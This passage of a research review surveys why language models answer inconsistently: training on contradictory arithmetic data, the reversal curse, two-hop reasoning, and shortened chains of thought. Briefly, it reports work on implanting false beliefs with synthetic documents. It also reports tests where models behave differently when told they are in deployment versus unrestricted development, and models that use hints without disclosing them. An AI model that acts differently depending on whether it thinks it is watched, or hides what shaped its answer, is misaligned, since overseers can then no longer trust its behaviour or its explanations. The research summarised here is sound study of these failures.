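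### An ideal compressor wouldn't prefer the truth

The theory also has a gap that better experiments wouldn't close. If half the solutions in a long stream are correct, the shortest possible code uses one bit to mark each solution as correct or wrong, and another log₂ N bits to identify which of the N errors a wrong solution contains. A code of b bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so this code gives the same probabilities as copying frequencies, and the aggregate share of correct solutions is exactly 50%.

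Perfect compression explains why any one random error is less probable than the truth, though frequency explains this equally well. Compression gives no reason for the truth to be more probable than all the errors combined, and neither does the training loss. If the correct answer appears half the time, the average loss from predicting "correct" or "wrong" is lowest, at 0.693, when "correct" is given a probability of 50%. At 59% the loss is 0.710, so the apparent preference for truth makes predictions of the training data slightly worse.

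The extra 9 points must therefore come from the network's limits, the way training works, or the measurement. The network may learn the correct rule well before it learns how errors are distributed. In that case, longer training or more capacity could move the share back towards 50%. These experiments don't settle the question, because the larger networks trained for less than one pass through their data.

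### Errors that the network can predict

After the failed tests, Krestnikov tried the idea that what matters is whether the network can predict which error a problem will have. In the new corpora, each wrong answer was the correct product of two numbers plus an amount from a fixed ten-entry table, and a digit in the problem determined which entry was used. If that digit was 7, for instance, the wrong answer might always be 12 too high. Each corpus still contained up to ten kinds of error, but a network that learns the link between digit and error can predict which kind comes next. Krestnikov calls this link a learnable selector.

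At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was about 55% with random errors and 43% with the learnable selector, where the table entry depended on one digit. When the entry depended on two or three digits, the networks learned the link much less well and the share was about 50%. The drop with one digit also appeared in networks with 1.12, 2.16 and 3.08 billion parameters.

This is the best evidence in the paper that predictability matters, and the number of possible errors can't explain the result. But it has several confounds, which Krestnikov acknowledges.

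The random and learnable corpora came from the same generator but contained different problems, so the networks may have been better at the arithmetic in one than in the other. Weaker arithmetic would lower the correct answer's share of the probability. Even with a share of 43%, the network favoured the correct answer over the wrong one that the selector picks, giving it 65% of the probability when only those two were compared. Together, the two averages suggest that the network gave roughly 43% to the correct answer, 23% to the selector's wrong answer and 34% to other wrong answers. A network that had fully learned the selector would have split its probability evenly between the correct answer and the selector's wrong answer, and given almost nothing to the rest. The billion-parameter networks may also have only partly learned the selector, because they trained for only 0.44 passes through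 the data.

The theory predicts a fall to 50% and no further, because a predictable error is no easier to compute or store than the truth. The extra 7 points need another explanation, and the obvious candidate is reduced confidence in the correct answer.

### A falsehood repeated the same way

The results for a single false rule are easier to trust because each problem has only one wrong answer, so pair accuracy isn't affected by probability being split among several wrong answers. In this setting, the networks usually favored whichever solution was more common in the training data. With equal numbers of correct and false solutions, 3.5-million-parameter networks gave the false one more probability on 53% of problems. That rose to 72% of problems when false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, and to 90% when they made up 80%.

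Random errors don't outweigh correct answers so easily, even when there are more of them. On problems with four random wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter network gave the correct solution a share of 36%, while a network that copied frequencies would give it 20%. Even a network that copied frequencies would usually be right if the software always picked the most probable answer. At the same four-to-one ratio, with the errors spread evenly over ten possibilities, the correct answer has a probability of 20% and each error has 8%.

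That probably accounts for much of what Krestnikov found when networks wrote their own solutions. Choosing the most probable token at every step, 86-million-parameter networks trained on random errors solved 52.8% of 500 problems, while those trained on coherent errors solved 35.6%. This is a real practical advantage, but it doesn't require the network to have any preference beyond the frequencies.

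Contradictions between false rules don't seem to make a network favor correct answers either. In one condition, wrong additions came out one too high and wrong subtractions two too low, so that 5 + 3 = 9 but 9 − 3 = 4. Checking one operation against the other would reveal the contradiction, yet the correct solution came out ahead in only 49% of comparisons. Training text that only lists such sums never requires the network to predict the conflict between them.

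Krestnikov tried to make the conflict visible by adding checks that tied a problem's answer to a different kind of task. Pair accuracy against a coherent false rule rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest networks and from 51% to 60% in the largest. This is consistent with the idea that a falsehood becomes harder to learn once its consequences appear in the text. There is no aggregate share for this condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

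There is less evidence from ordinary text. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names either at random or by a fixed scheme, such as changing France to Japan and Paris to Tokyo throughout. With the fixed scheme, the original paragraph won 46% to 49% of comparisons. With random replacements it won about 71%, but this number means very little because so many replacements are possible. An attempt to calculate the correct version's aggregate share under random replacement failed. Each passage had an average of 2,764 wrong versions, and even networks trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct version a share of at most 5.6%.

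### Related evidence on noisy training data

Systematic errors also did more damage than random ones in other experiments, though none used Krestnikov's design. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a network that learned from problems with up to 10 digits and then trained on its own answers to longer ones. In further training on 19-digit problems, it performed well even when random labels replaced up to 80% of the answers. Training on its own answers hurt its performance more than training on equally inaccurate answers with random errors, presumably because its own mistakes followed patterns. The network had already learned the task before the random labels were introduced, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to a network trained from scratch.

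*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) found that random noise had only a minor effect on the pretraining loss of GPT-2 models. Such noise is much easier to ignore than a plausible wrong answer.

How far an error spreads within a solution also matters. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer in which language models tolerated many isolated errors, such as a single miscalculation, but were very sensitive to logical errors that corrupt every later step. This could confound Krestnikov's results, because the false rules affected about three steps per solution and the random errors only one. In a control with random errors in equally many steps, pair accuracy fell from 79.5% to 74.5%, still far above the 47.2% for the false rule. The control makes the number of steps a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because splitting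 inflates the 74.5%.

A preference for simple rules can also keep a network from learning the true rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that this could happen to transformers learning a rule about strings of bits when random flips had corrupted some of the input. The best available predictor from corrupted inputs is often simpler than the true rule, and the networks were biased towards simple functions. The experiments used uniformly random inputs with independent flips, which are very different from misinformation in text.

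*Believe It or Not* (2025) is closer to that problem. Researchers implanted false facts in existing language models by training them further on synthetic documents that all supported the same falsehood. The models usually began to answer in line with it after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though the most implausible facts needed more. So what a model already knows makes a consistent falsehood somewhat harder to implant, unlike in Krestnikov's networks, which were trained on the truth and the false rule at the same time.

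### Different answers in different company

Contradictory training data needn't lead a network to one fixed compromise. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small transformers on pairs of facts, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. In each pair, either both facts were correct or random answers replaced both. A network that recognises the first fact as false can therefore predict the second one better. If a fraction ρ of the pairs are true and there are very many possible answers, recognising this saves

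−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second answer. That is 1 bit when half the pairs are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The networks first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true pairs from false ones. They gave the correct second answer a high probability after a true first fact, but were much less confident in it after a false one, although the question was the same. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that false statements biased the later predictions of ordinary pretrained language models. This bias has some basis in real text, since two reported events in a collection of news articles were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were independent.

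This behaviour is correct for predicting text, but it is inconsistent if consistency means agreement among outputs, because the answer about Churchill depends on an unrelated sentence about France. The inconsistency also takes extra work, since the network has to store and use a signal for truth when it would be simpler to give the same answer in every context. "Truth" here means only the answer that is frequent in training, and the false answers were random, so the experiment can't show whether a network would detect a falsehood that is always the same.

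### What extra capacity changes

Adding parameters didn't help networks favor the correct solution over one that followed a single false rule, which suggests that a lack of parameters doesn't cause their contradictory outputs. In Krestnikov's tests on new problems, with equally long solutions, the correct solution's share stayed between 49.4% and 52.4% as networks grew from 3.5 million to 474 million parameters. Krestnikov didn't measure agreement between repeated answers, but a network that splits its probability evenly between two answers, and samples according to those probabilities, would contradict itself about half the time when asked the same question twice.

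For random errors, the correct solution's share rose with network size. This gives the shortage claim weak support at best, since larger networks are also better at the algebra, the measure is less biased for them, and the largest ones had a different design. The results don't support the optimum claim either. Splitting the probability does minimize the training loss, but it would do so even with unlimited parameters, so no shortage is involved. These experiments don't test the selection claim, because the networks had no way to vary how much processing they did.

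## Facts that models cannot reverse or combine

The training data for Krestnikov's networks contained contradictions. But a model's answers can also be inconsistent when all its training data is true. For example, it may correctly name Bob's mother but fail to name Bob when asked who that woman's son is. Or it may correctly name Bob's mother and her boss when asked about each separately, but get "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" wrong.

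### Why one direction doesn't give the other

A phone book sorted by name contains everything needed to find out whose number is 555-0142, but a reader would have to go through it line by line. A second book, sorted by number, would make the search quick but take about as much paper as the first. Similarly, a network that has stored "A is B" so that A leads to B may have no quick way to get from B to A.

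Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this with invented celebrities. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts appeared only with the name first, thirty only with the description first, and thirty in both orders. The third group was meant to help the model learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order.

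The largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time when a question followed the order of the training sentences. When the question reversed that order, the model was right at most 0.1% of the time, and it didn't give the correct name a detectably higher probability than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but didn't name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker than that from the invented celebrities, because outsiders don't know which sentences GPT-4 trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss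 private individuals. But Llama-1 models without that kind of training had the same difficulty.

GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the models weren't missing the rule itself. GPT-4 fails when the fact is stored only in its parameters.

Failing to reverse a fact isn't always inconsistent. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid statement. All whales are mammals, for example, but not all mammals are whales. A model also doesn't contradict itself by saying it doesn't know who Pfeiffer's son is, though it does if it names somebody else. The accuracy figures count both answers as failures.

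### Lack of room or lack of practice

A shortage of parameters can't explain these results. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, a network with 175 billion parameters could hold 350 billion bits, so 90 more short facts would take up a negligible share. The 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 also did no worse at reversal than the version 500 times its size.

The training objective is a more likely cause. When a network trains on "A is B", the loss depends on the probability it gives to B after A and does not reward predicting A from B. Berglund and colleagues sketched this explanation, and later work supports it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%.

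That comparison involves two quite different models. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, had much more control because they trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on invented families. Suppose the training text says "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the rule that "father" and "son" are inverses, but it still means going from A to B. With suitable training data, the networks got over 95% of such questions right. Accuracy was far lower on "Who is the father of B?", which requires no rule but means going from B to A. The gap was just as large for symmetric relations such as "friend", where the reversed sentence uses the same word.

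The gap almost disappeared for facts that the training text gave in both orders, such as "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A". It was also absent in a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Zhu and colleagues regard that result as only qualitative. Together, these results are strong evidence that the order of the training text causes the failure.

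Economy may still contribute to these failures. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified one-layer transformer. It uses an earlier result that training pushes such a network towards the smallest weights that fit the data, where size is measured by the nuclear norm. This norm is low when the rows of a matrix repeat each other.

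For example, a 2 × 2 matrix can represent facts about one couple, Alice and Bob, with a column for each name in the question and a row for each name in the answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a 1 in Alice's column and Bob's row. The nuclear norm is 1 if the cell for the reverse fact, in Bob's column and Alice's row, stays at 0, and 2 if that cell also holds a 1. The solution with the smallest norm therefore leaves out the reverse.

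If the training data also includes two sentences that contain no information, "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", three cells must hold a 1. The norm is then √5 ≈ 2.24 if the reverse cell holds a 0 and 2 if it holds a 1, so the solution with the smallest norm now includes the reverse, although it appears in no training sentence.

Ma and colleagues call such sentences an identity bridge. Adding them to the training data of a language model with 1 billion parameters raised its success on reversal tasks from nearly zero to about 50%. Their proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, and it holds part of the network fixed, so it may not explain why the larger model improved. But it shows that the same way of saving resources, a preference for small weights, can either leave out the reverse fact or supply it, depending on what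 else is in the training data. Similarly, weight decay favoured the rule for modular addition only when the training data contained enough sums.

### What the remedies store

Other remedies train the network in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, so every word was used twice. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

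A different approach hides some of the words in a sentence and has the network fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two versions of it using facts about fictional celebrities. With ordinary next-word training, networks answered close to 0% of reversed questions correctly. With fill-in-the-blank training, BERT-Large, an older network that reads text in both directions, answered 86.4% correctly, and Gemma-3 4B, a more typical language model, answered 45%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for.

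They then examined whether these networks kept one record of a fact or two. If there were a single record, the network's internal activity should look similar when it retrieves the fact in either direction. Instead the two patterns were far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't tell the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the networks had probably learned a second entry, much like the phone book sorted by number. (Their classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link might have escaped it.)

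If they are right, storing a fact so that a network can recall it in either direction can take about twice the space. Leaving out the reverse then saves storage, but networks with plenty of room leave it out too, so the saving isn't necessarily the cause.

A network with a different design might not need the second entry. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) attribute the curse to how transformers bind concepts. They report that a network built to predict internal representations can overcome it without training on reversed text or on filling in blanks.

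### Reversal in recent models

The gap is much smaller in recent commercial models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original passage. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions.

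These figures don't show that newer networks can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order. The models may have seen both orders, because many facts on Wikipedia appear elsewhere on the web in the other order and nobody controlled the training data.

Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. However, a model could also pick the right option with only one direction stored. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and "Oasis" is one of the options, the model needs only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk. Reasoning could help in the same way if the model writes down some likely bands and checks each one in the direction it learned, though this would use extra tokens.

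### Two lookups in one pass

"Who is Bob's mother's boss?" is a two-hop question, because answering it requires looking up two facts in succession. Say Bob's mother is Mary and Mary's boss is Ann. During a forward pass, each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. If the network looks up Bob's mother in layer 5 and Mary's boss in layer 9, it can get to Ann. If it stores Mary's boss only in layer 3, it can't look up Ann in that pass, because it doesn't identify Mary until layer 5.

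To answer "Who is Mary's boss's mother?", a model must first recall who Mary's boss is. Other questions need that fact second, after the model has worked out that the person in question is Mary. To handle every combination in one forward pass, a network seems to need each fact twice, in an early layer and again in a later one. Chain of thought removes this need because once the model writes "Mary", the next forward pass reads that word at the first layer and can use the same stored facts again.

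Suppose 1,000 people each have a mother, a boss, a best friend and a doctor, all picked at random from the same 1,000. Identifying one person takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so storing the 4,000 facts takes about 40,000 bits. There are 1,000 × 4 × 4 = 16,000 two-hop questions, and storing a table of their answers takes about 160,000 bits. The last column uses Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

| What the network stores | How it answers two-hop questions | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
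|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | Two lookups, with the first result written down | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Each fact twice | Two lookups in one pass | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Every two-hop answer separately | One lookup | 160,000 | 80,000 |

With three hops, the totals would be 40,000, 120,000 and 640,000 bits.

Chain of thought lets a network store less but requires it to generate more tokens. If every name is a single token, the network with one copy of each fact needs two passes to answer a two-hop question, and the network with two copies needs one. The computation in a pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so two passes through 20,000 parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 40,000. The smaller network uses half the memory. Real chains of thought take more computation than this because they contain many more words than the one name. However, the larger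 network has to run its extra parameters for every token, even when a question needs only one fact.

### Looking for the second copy

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested whether real networks store facts twice. They generated sets of 1,000 to 250,000 fictional people and gave each person 17 relations to random other people and four properties, such as a birth city. They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on these facts, using ten two-hop questions for every question about a single fact.

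Johnston and colleagues estimated how many bits each network had stored. For single facts, the estimate is the number of bits in the data minus the number the network still fails to predict, as measured by its loss. For two-hop questions, the estimate depends on assumptions about how the network works, because the same performance implies about twice as many stored bits if every fact needs two copies. They calculated the estimate under each assumption and looked for the assumption that gave a result closest to 2 bits per parameter.

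Without chain of thought, the results fit networks storing two copies of the facts far better than networks storing one copy or a separate table of answers. With chain of thought, the networks learned more than they could have if they stored two copies, and approached the amount expected if they stored one.

The networks' mistakes also suggested that they did not store one reusable copy of each fact. A network with such a copy should be able to use the fact in either position of a two-hop question. The researchers trained the networks on every fact as a question of its own, but kept some facts out of the first or second position in two-hop questions. Without chain of thought, the networks could answer a new two-hop question only if each fact had already appeared in the same position during training. For example, a network that had seen "Mary's boss is Ann" only as a single fact could not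 use it in the second position.

The networks that used chain of thought always handled facts kept out of the second position but never people kept out of the first, and their results in other cases varied between runs. One reusable copy should have been enough for all of these cases. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the networks had trouble writing names in positions where those names had never occurred.

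The capacity estimate is also uncertain, because the networks in the main runs stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter for single facts. If that is the true limit, a rough calculation from the two-hop results gives about 1.6 copies of each fact instead of two. The researchers also used simple classifiers to look for the intermediate name ("Mary") in the networks' internal activity, but found no clear sign of it, even in networks that combined facts successfully. Results from deeper networks, with 12 layers instead of four, were less consistent. Two copies of each fact is still the best explanation of how these networks behaved, but no one has observed the copies directly.

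A small network can also end up with a wasteful solution. When each person had four relations instead of 17, some networks memorised two-hop answers separately, scarcely learned the single facts, and failed on every kind of new question. With four relations, improving one two-hop answer reduced the total loss 2.5 times (10/4) as much as improving one single fact by the same amount, compared with about 0.6 times (10/17) with 17 relations. These networks therefore filled up with two-hop answers first, and would have had to get worse before they could make room for single facts. Johnston and colleagues say that the networks had the capacity to do substantially better. Their wrong answers came from both a shortage of space and a training process that used the space badly.

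### What fixed depth rules out

Two lookups take only a few layers. Limited depth is a more basic obstacle when the number of steps grows with the length of the input, as in deciding whether a route connects two points on a map of any size.

Theorists study this by comparing a forward pass with a circuit. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the standard result, which Merrill and Sabharwal published in 2023. The result assumes a fixed number of layers, a context length at most polynomial in the input length n, and numbers with on the order of log n bits each. Under those conditions, a circuit family in TC⁰ can compute one forward pass. Circuits in this class have a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates, which can compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1).

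Turning this into a limit on transformers requires a problem that TC⁰ circuits can't solve. Route-finding is probably one, but *Let Me Think!* (2025) makes clear that this depends on standard but unproven assumptions in complexity theory. According to *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), the proven limits on TC⁰ circuits are too weak to settle the question. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first limits on multi-layer language models that need no unproven assumption. They used a different method, which counts how much information can pass between parts of the network.

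Making the layers wider instead is impractical. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that, to find routes with a fixed number of layers, a model would probably need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. It is enough for the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the size of the map adds only a constant number of layers.

Chain of thought helps if it is long enough. With about log n steps on an input of length n, a transformer still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. With a number of steps proportional to n, it can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading of the input (*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, 2026). With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial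 time (*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) attributes this result to Merrill and Sabharwal). The proofs typically use the written tokens to record the state of a simulated computer after each step (*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026). They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives an example of the tradeoff between layers and tokens. It studies a family of questions built up from smaller questions. A transformer with a fixed number of layers needs chain of thought to answer them, and n tokens are enough for a question of size n. A transformer without chain of thought can answer them if its number of layers grows with log n.

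These theorems have little bearing on reversal or two-hop questions, which take a small, fixed number of steps. They also concern accuracy, and a network can be wrong about many maps without contradicting itself.

### Whether size closes the gap

Larger networks help when there are too many facts to store. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy on father-and-son questions that followed the order used in training fell below 5% when the training text covered 200,000 invented families, and adding layers recovered much of the loss. Scale improved recall less than storage in tests by Calderon and colleagues. As Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they hadn't stored fell from 85% to 23%, but a larger share of the remaining errors were failures to recall stored facts. Some of that shift is unavoidable, because a model that stores few facts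 has few stored facts it can fail to recall.

Size alone doesn't seem to be enough for two-hop questions either. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts in a single pass after training on them, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. A model with 8 billion parameters has room for a second copy of a few facts, so lack of space probably isn't the reason. Perhaps pretraining presents real facts in so many contexts that the network stores them in several layers, while brief training on an invented fact stores it in only one. That would fit what Johnston and colleagues found, which is that a model could use a fact in the second position only if the fact had been in that position during training.

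Tests on real facts can overestimate how well models combine them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" only because that name often appears near hers. So they left out questions where the two names might have appeared together in training.

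The reversal curse gives the shortage claim almost no support for parameters, since huge networks fail on a few dozen facts and small ones succeed after different training. It gives more support for reasoning tokens, because GPT-5 did better on reversed questions when it could use them. Two-hop questions support the shortage claim more directly. Without chain of thought, a network of a given size learned to combine fewer facts, though these experiments measured errors, not contradictions. The optimum claim has conditional support. If each fact needs two copies, a one-pass network with room for only 40,000 bits must get some questions in the toy example wrong, and the limits on fixed depth imply unavoidable errors on long enough problems. None of this tests the selection claim, because the researchers decided whether the models could reason before answering.

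## Reasoning models made to think less

In the two-hop experiments, networks did better when they could write down the intermediate name. Reasoning models write much more, often thousands of tokens per question, and developers have tried to shorten this text without losing accuracy. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, tested whether shorter reasoning also makes a model's answers less consistent. In their tests it did, but the reason is much less clear.

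### Ways to shorten a chain of thought

Some methods limit how much a model writes without retraining it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes three types. A router determines whether a question needs reasoning before the model starts. A fixed budget caps the number of reasoning tokens. An early-exit method monitors the reasoning as the model writes it to determine when to stop. Other methods retrain the model, for example by giving higher rewards for short correct answers. The training method *LC-R1* targets models' tendency to keep double-checking an answer after they have found it.

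Yang and colleagues used two methods that need no training. NoThinking fills in the model's reasoning with a single sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", so the model goes straight to its answer. Simple Token-Budget prompts the model to use fewer tokens than its average for that type of task, and cuts off any response that reaches the average. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the budget was 9,507 tokens on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 300 tokens on harmful requests.

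### What the benchmark counts as inconsistent

Their benchmark, ICBench, measures three kinds of inconsistency in eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

- Inconsistency across task settings means that a model gives different final answers to the same question in different circumstances. For example, the prompt may say that the model is in a strictly regulated deployment or in an unrestricted development environment, or that the user is on a free or a paid plan. Other pairs compare a maths problem with and without answer options, and a stated opinion with a choice of action.
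- Inconsistency between training objective and behaviour means that a hint changes the model's answer to a multiple-choice maths problem. The hint may be that most students chose A, or the prompt may contain three worked examples that all have A as the answer.
- Inconsistency between reasoning and explanation covers three failures. The final answer may differ from the one in the chain of thought, the explanation may present a guess as a careful derivation, or the model may use a hint without mentioning it.

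Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether responses were inconsistent. Some of the inconsistencies it counted are not faults, because the development prompt tells the model that no moderation constraints apply. A model that refuses a request in deployment but answers it in development is partly following instructions.

Models also vary between runs of an identical prompt, so Yang and colleagues corrected for this. For each question, they measured how often answers from two different settings disagreed and subtracted how often repeated answers within the original setting disagreed. They counted negative results as zero. The normalised score is

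average excess disagreement / (1 − average disagreement between repeats)

If repeats disagree 20% of the time and answers from different settings disagree 40% of the time, the score is (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. This correction deliberately excludes the simplest kind of inconsistency, different answers to an identical prompt, so the score can't show whether shorter reasoning makes a model less repeatable. Counting negative values as zero also raises the score when answers are noisy, even if changing the setting has no effect.

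### Results for two Qwen3 models

With full reasoning, larger models were generally more consistent, but the comparison between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B was mixed. The 8B model had the lower inconsistency score on five of eight tests. It was much less affected by hints on OlympiadBench problems (0.117 compared with 0.358), but more inconsistent between its stated opinions and chosen actions (0.408 compared with 0.327).

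Both shortening methods made both models more inconsistent, in every pair of settings and with every type of hint. With hints, NoThinking nearly doubled the inconsistency, and the 8B model became less consistent than the 4B model. Most of these results appear only in a bar chart, but there are exact figures for the share of changed answers in which a model used a hint or setting without mentioning it.

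| Method | Influence not mentioned, 4B | Influence not mentioned, 8B | Reasoning as share of response, 4B | Reasoning as share of response, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 12.8% | 11.9% | 83% | 78% |
| Token budget | 16.8% | 15.8% | 37% | 33% |
| NoThinking | 25.6% | 33.8% | none | none |

Part of the increase under NoThinking is probably automatic, because a model can normally mention a hint in either its chain of thought or its final explanation, and NoThinking removes the chain of thought.

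These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be less sensitive. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant and thinking modes in five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs in both modes, and two were slightly less consistent in thinking mode. When only the demographic details of a scenario changed, thinking reduced the share of scenarios with conflicting verdicts from 30% to 10% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 20% to 10% for GPT-5.5. Each test had only ten scenarios, so these differences amount to one or two scenarios each.

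### Lazy thinking or missing steps

Yang and colleagues suggest that limited reasoning time may lead stronger models into "lazy thinking", where they rely on hints or on shallow patterns such as always choosing option A. Their data don't distinguish this from two explanations that are more ordinary.

One is that the software cut off the response before the model had answered. The token budget was the model's average response length, so any response that would normally run longer could be cut off. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a problem about logarithms, the model ran out of tokens in the middle of its calculation when it had no hint. With a hint, it answered B straight away and then gave its working. GPT-4.1-mini labelled this inconsistent because only one response had an answer. But the model never gave two conflicting answers, and B is correct. Yang and colleagues don't say how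 many of their cases are like this.

Cut-off responses are unlikely to explain the results for NoThinking, because the tight cap applied only to the token-budget method. But the results don't show laziness either, since the researchers removed the reasoning. A model that can't work out a hard problem has to guess, so it should probably take a hint that it should ignore if it had solved the problem. The researchers even told the model in the prompt that the extra information might hint at the likely answer and that it could decide whether to use it.

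The larger model's worse result may have a similar explanation. Qwen3-8B normally wrote more than Qwen3-4B, an average of 12,406 tokens compared with 9,921 on OlympiadBench, so NoThinking removed more of its text. It may have relied more on written steps. This is also a guess, and a comparison of two models can't settle it.

The length of a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show how much the reasoning contributes, especially in small models trained on the output of larger ones, as all eight of these were. *ReEfBench* (Fu, 2026) found that such models copy the length of their teachers' reasoning without matching its logical effectiveness, and that deep reasoning doesn't require long text.

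Yang and colleagues don't report how accurate the models were at each length, which matters because wrong answers tend to be less stable than right ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when a chain of thought was cut partway through and the model wrote the rest again, the original answer was more likely to reappear if it was correct. So a method that makes a model wrong more often will usually make it less consistent too, whether or not the model relies on shortcuts. A better test of lazy thinking would use only completed responses and check whether the changed answers moved towards the hint or scattered.

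But less reasoning doesn't always mean less consistency. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam in five waves, with and without an irrelevant passage in the questions. The passage lowered the consistency score of models that reason by default by 0.015. It raised the score of models without a reasoning mode by about 0.017, because they gave the same wrong answer more often. Reasoning didn't reduce the loss of accuracy, but it kept the models from settling on one wrong answer.

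### How much reasoning is dispensable

If most of a chain of thought does nothing useful, removing it shouldn't make the answers worse. *DyCon* (2026) reports that the correct answer typically first appears in the first third to half of the reasoning. The rest may still be useful, because the model can't look up the correct answer and later steps may check for errors.

Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, had three reasoning models answer each of 400 AIME questions five times. Choosing the shortest solution worked nearly as well as self-consistency, which takes the most common answer.

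| Method | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 85.0% | 81.0% | 89.5% |
| Shortest of five | 89.0% | 85.2% | 92.5% |
| Vote among five | 89.2% | 86.2% | 93.0% |
| Longest of five | 78.2% | 74.9% | 85.5% |

Taking the shortest solution also saves tokens, because the software can stop the other four attempts as soon as one finishes. Voting isn't possible on programming problems because two correct programs rarely match. On those problems, taking the shortest solution raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 2.7 points but didn't help Grok-3-mini.

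All five attempts ran without a length limit, and an attempt may be short because the model found a good approach early. Stopping a long attempt at the same length wouldn't give the model that approach, so these attempts aren't evidence that a model can safely think less.

The results do show a lot of inconsistency. DeepSeek-R1's shortest solutions were right 10.8 percentage points more often than its longest ones on the same questions, so on at least 43 of the 400 questions, the shortest solution was right and the longest was wrong. A cap on reasoning can't have caused these conflicts, because the model's reasoning wasn't capped.

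Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, removed text directly. They used a language model to map which reasoning steps support which later ones, deleted every step that didn't lead to the final answer, and had the original model answer again from what was left. One of their problems is to find f(0) when

f(x) + f(2x) + f(2 − x) + f(x + 1) = x

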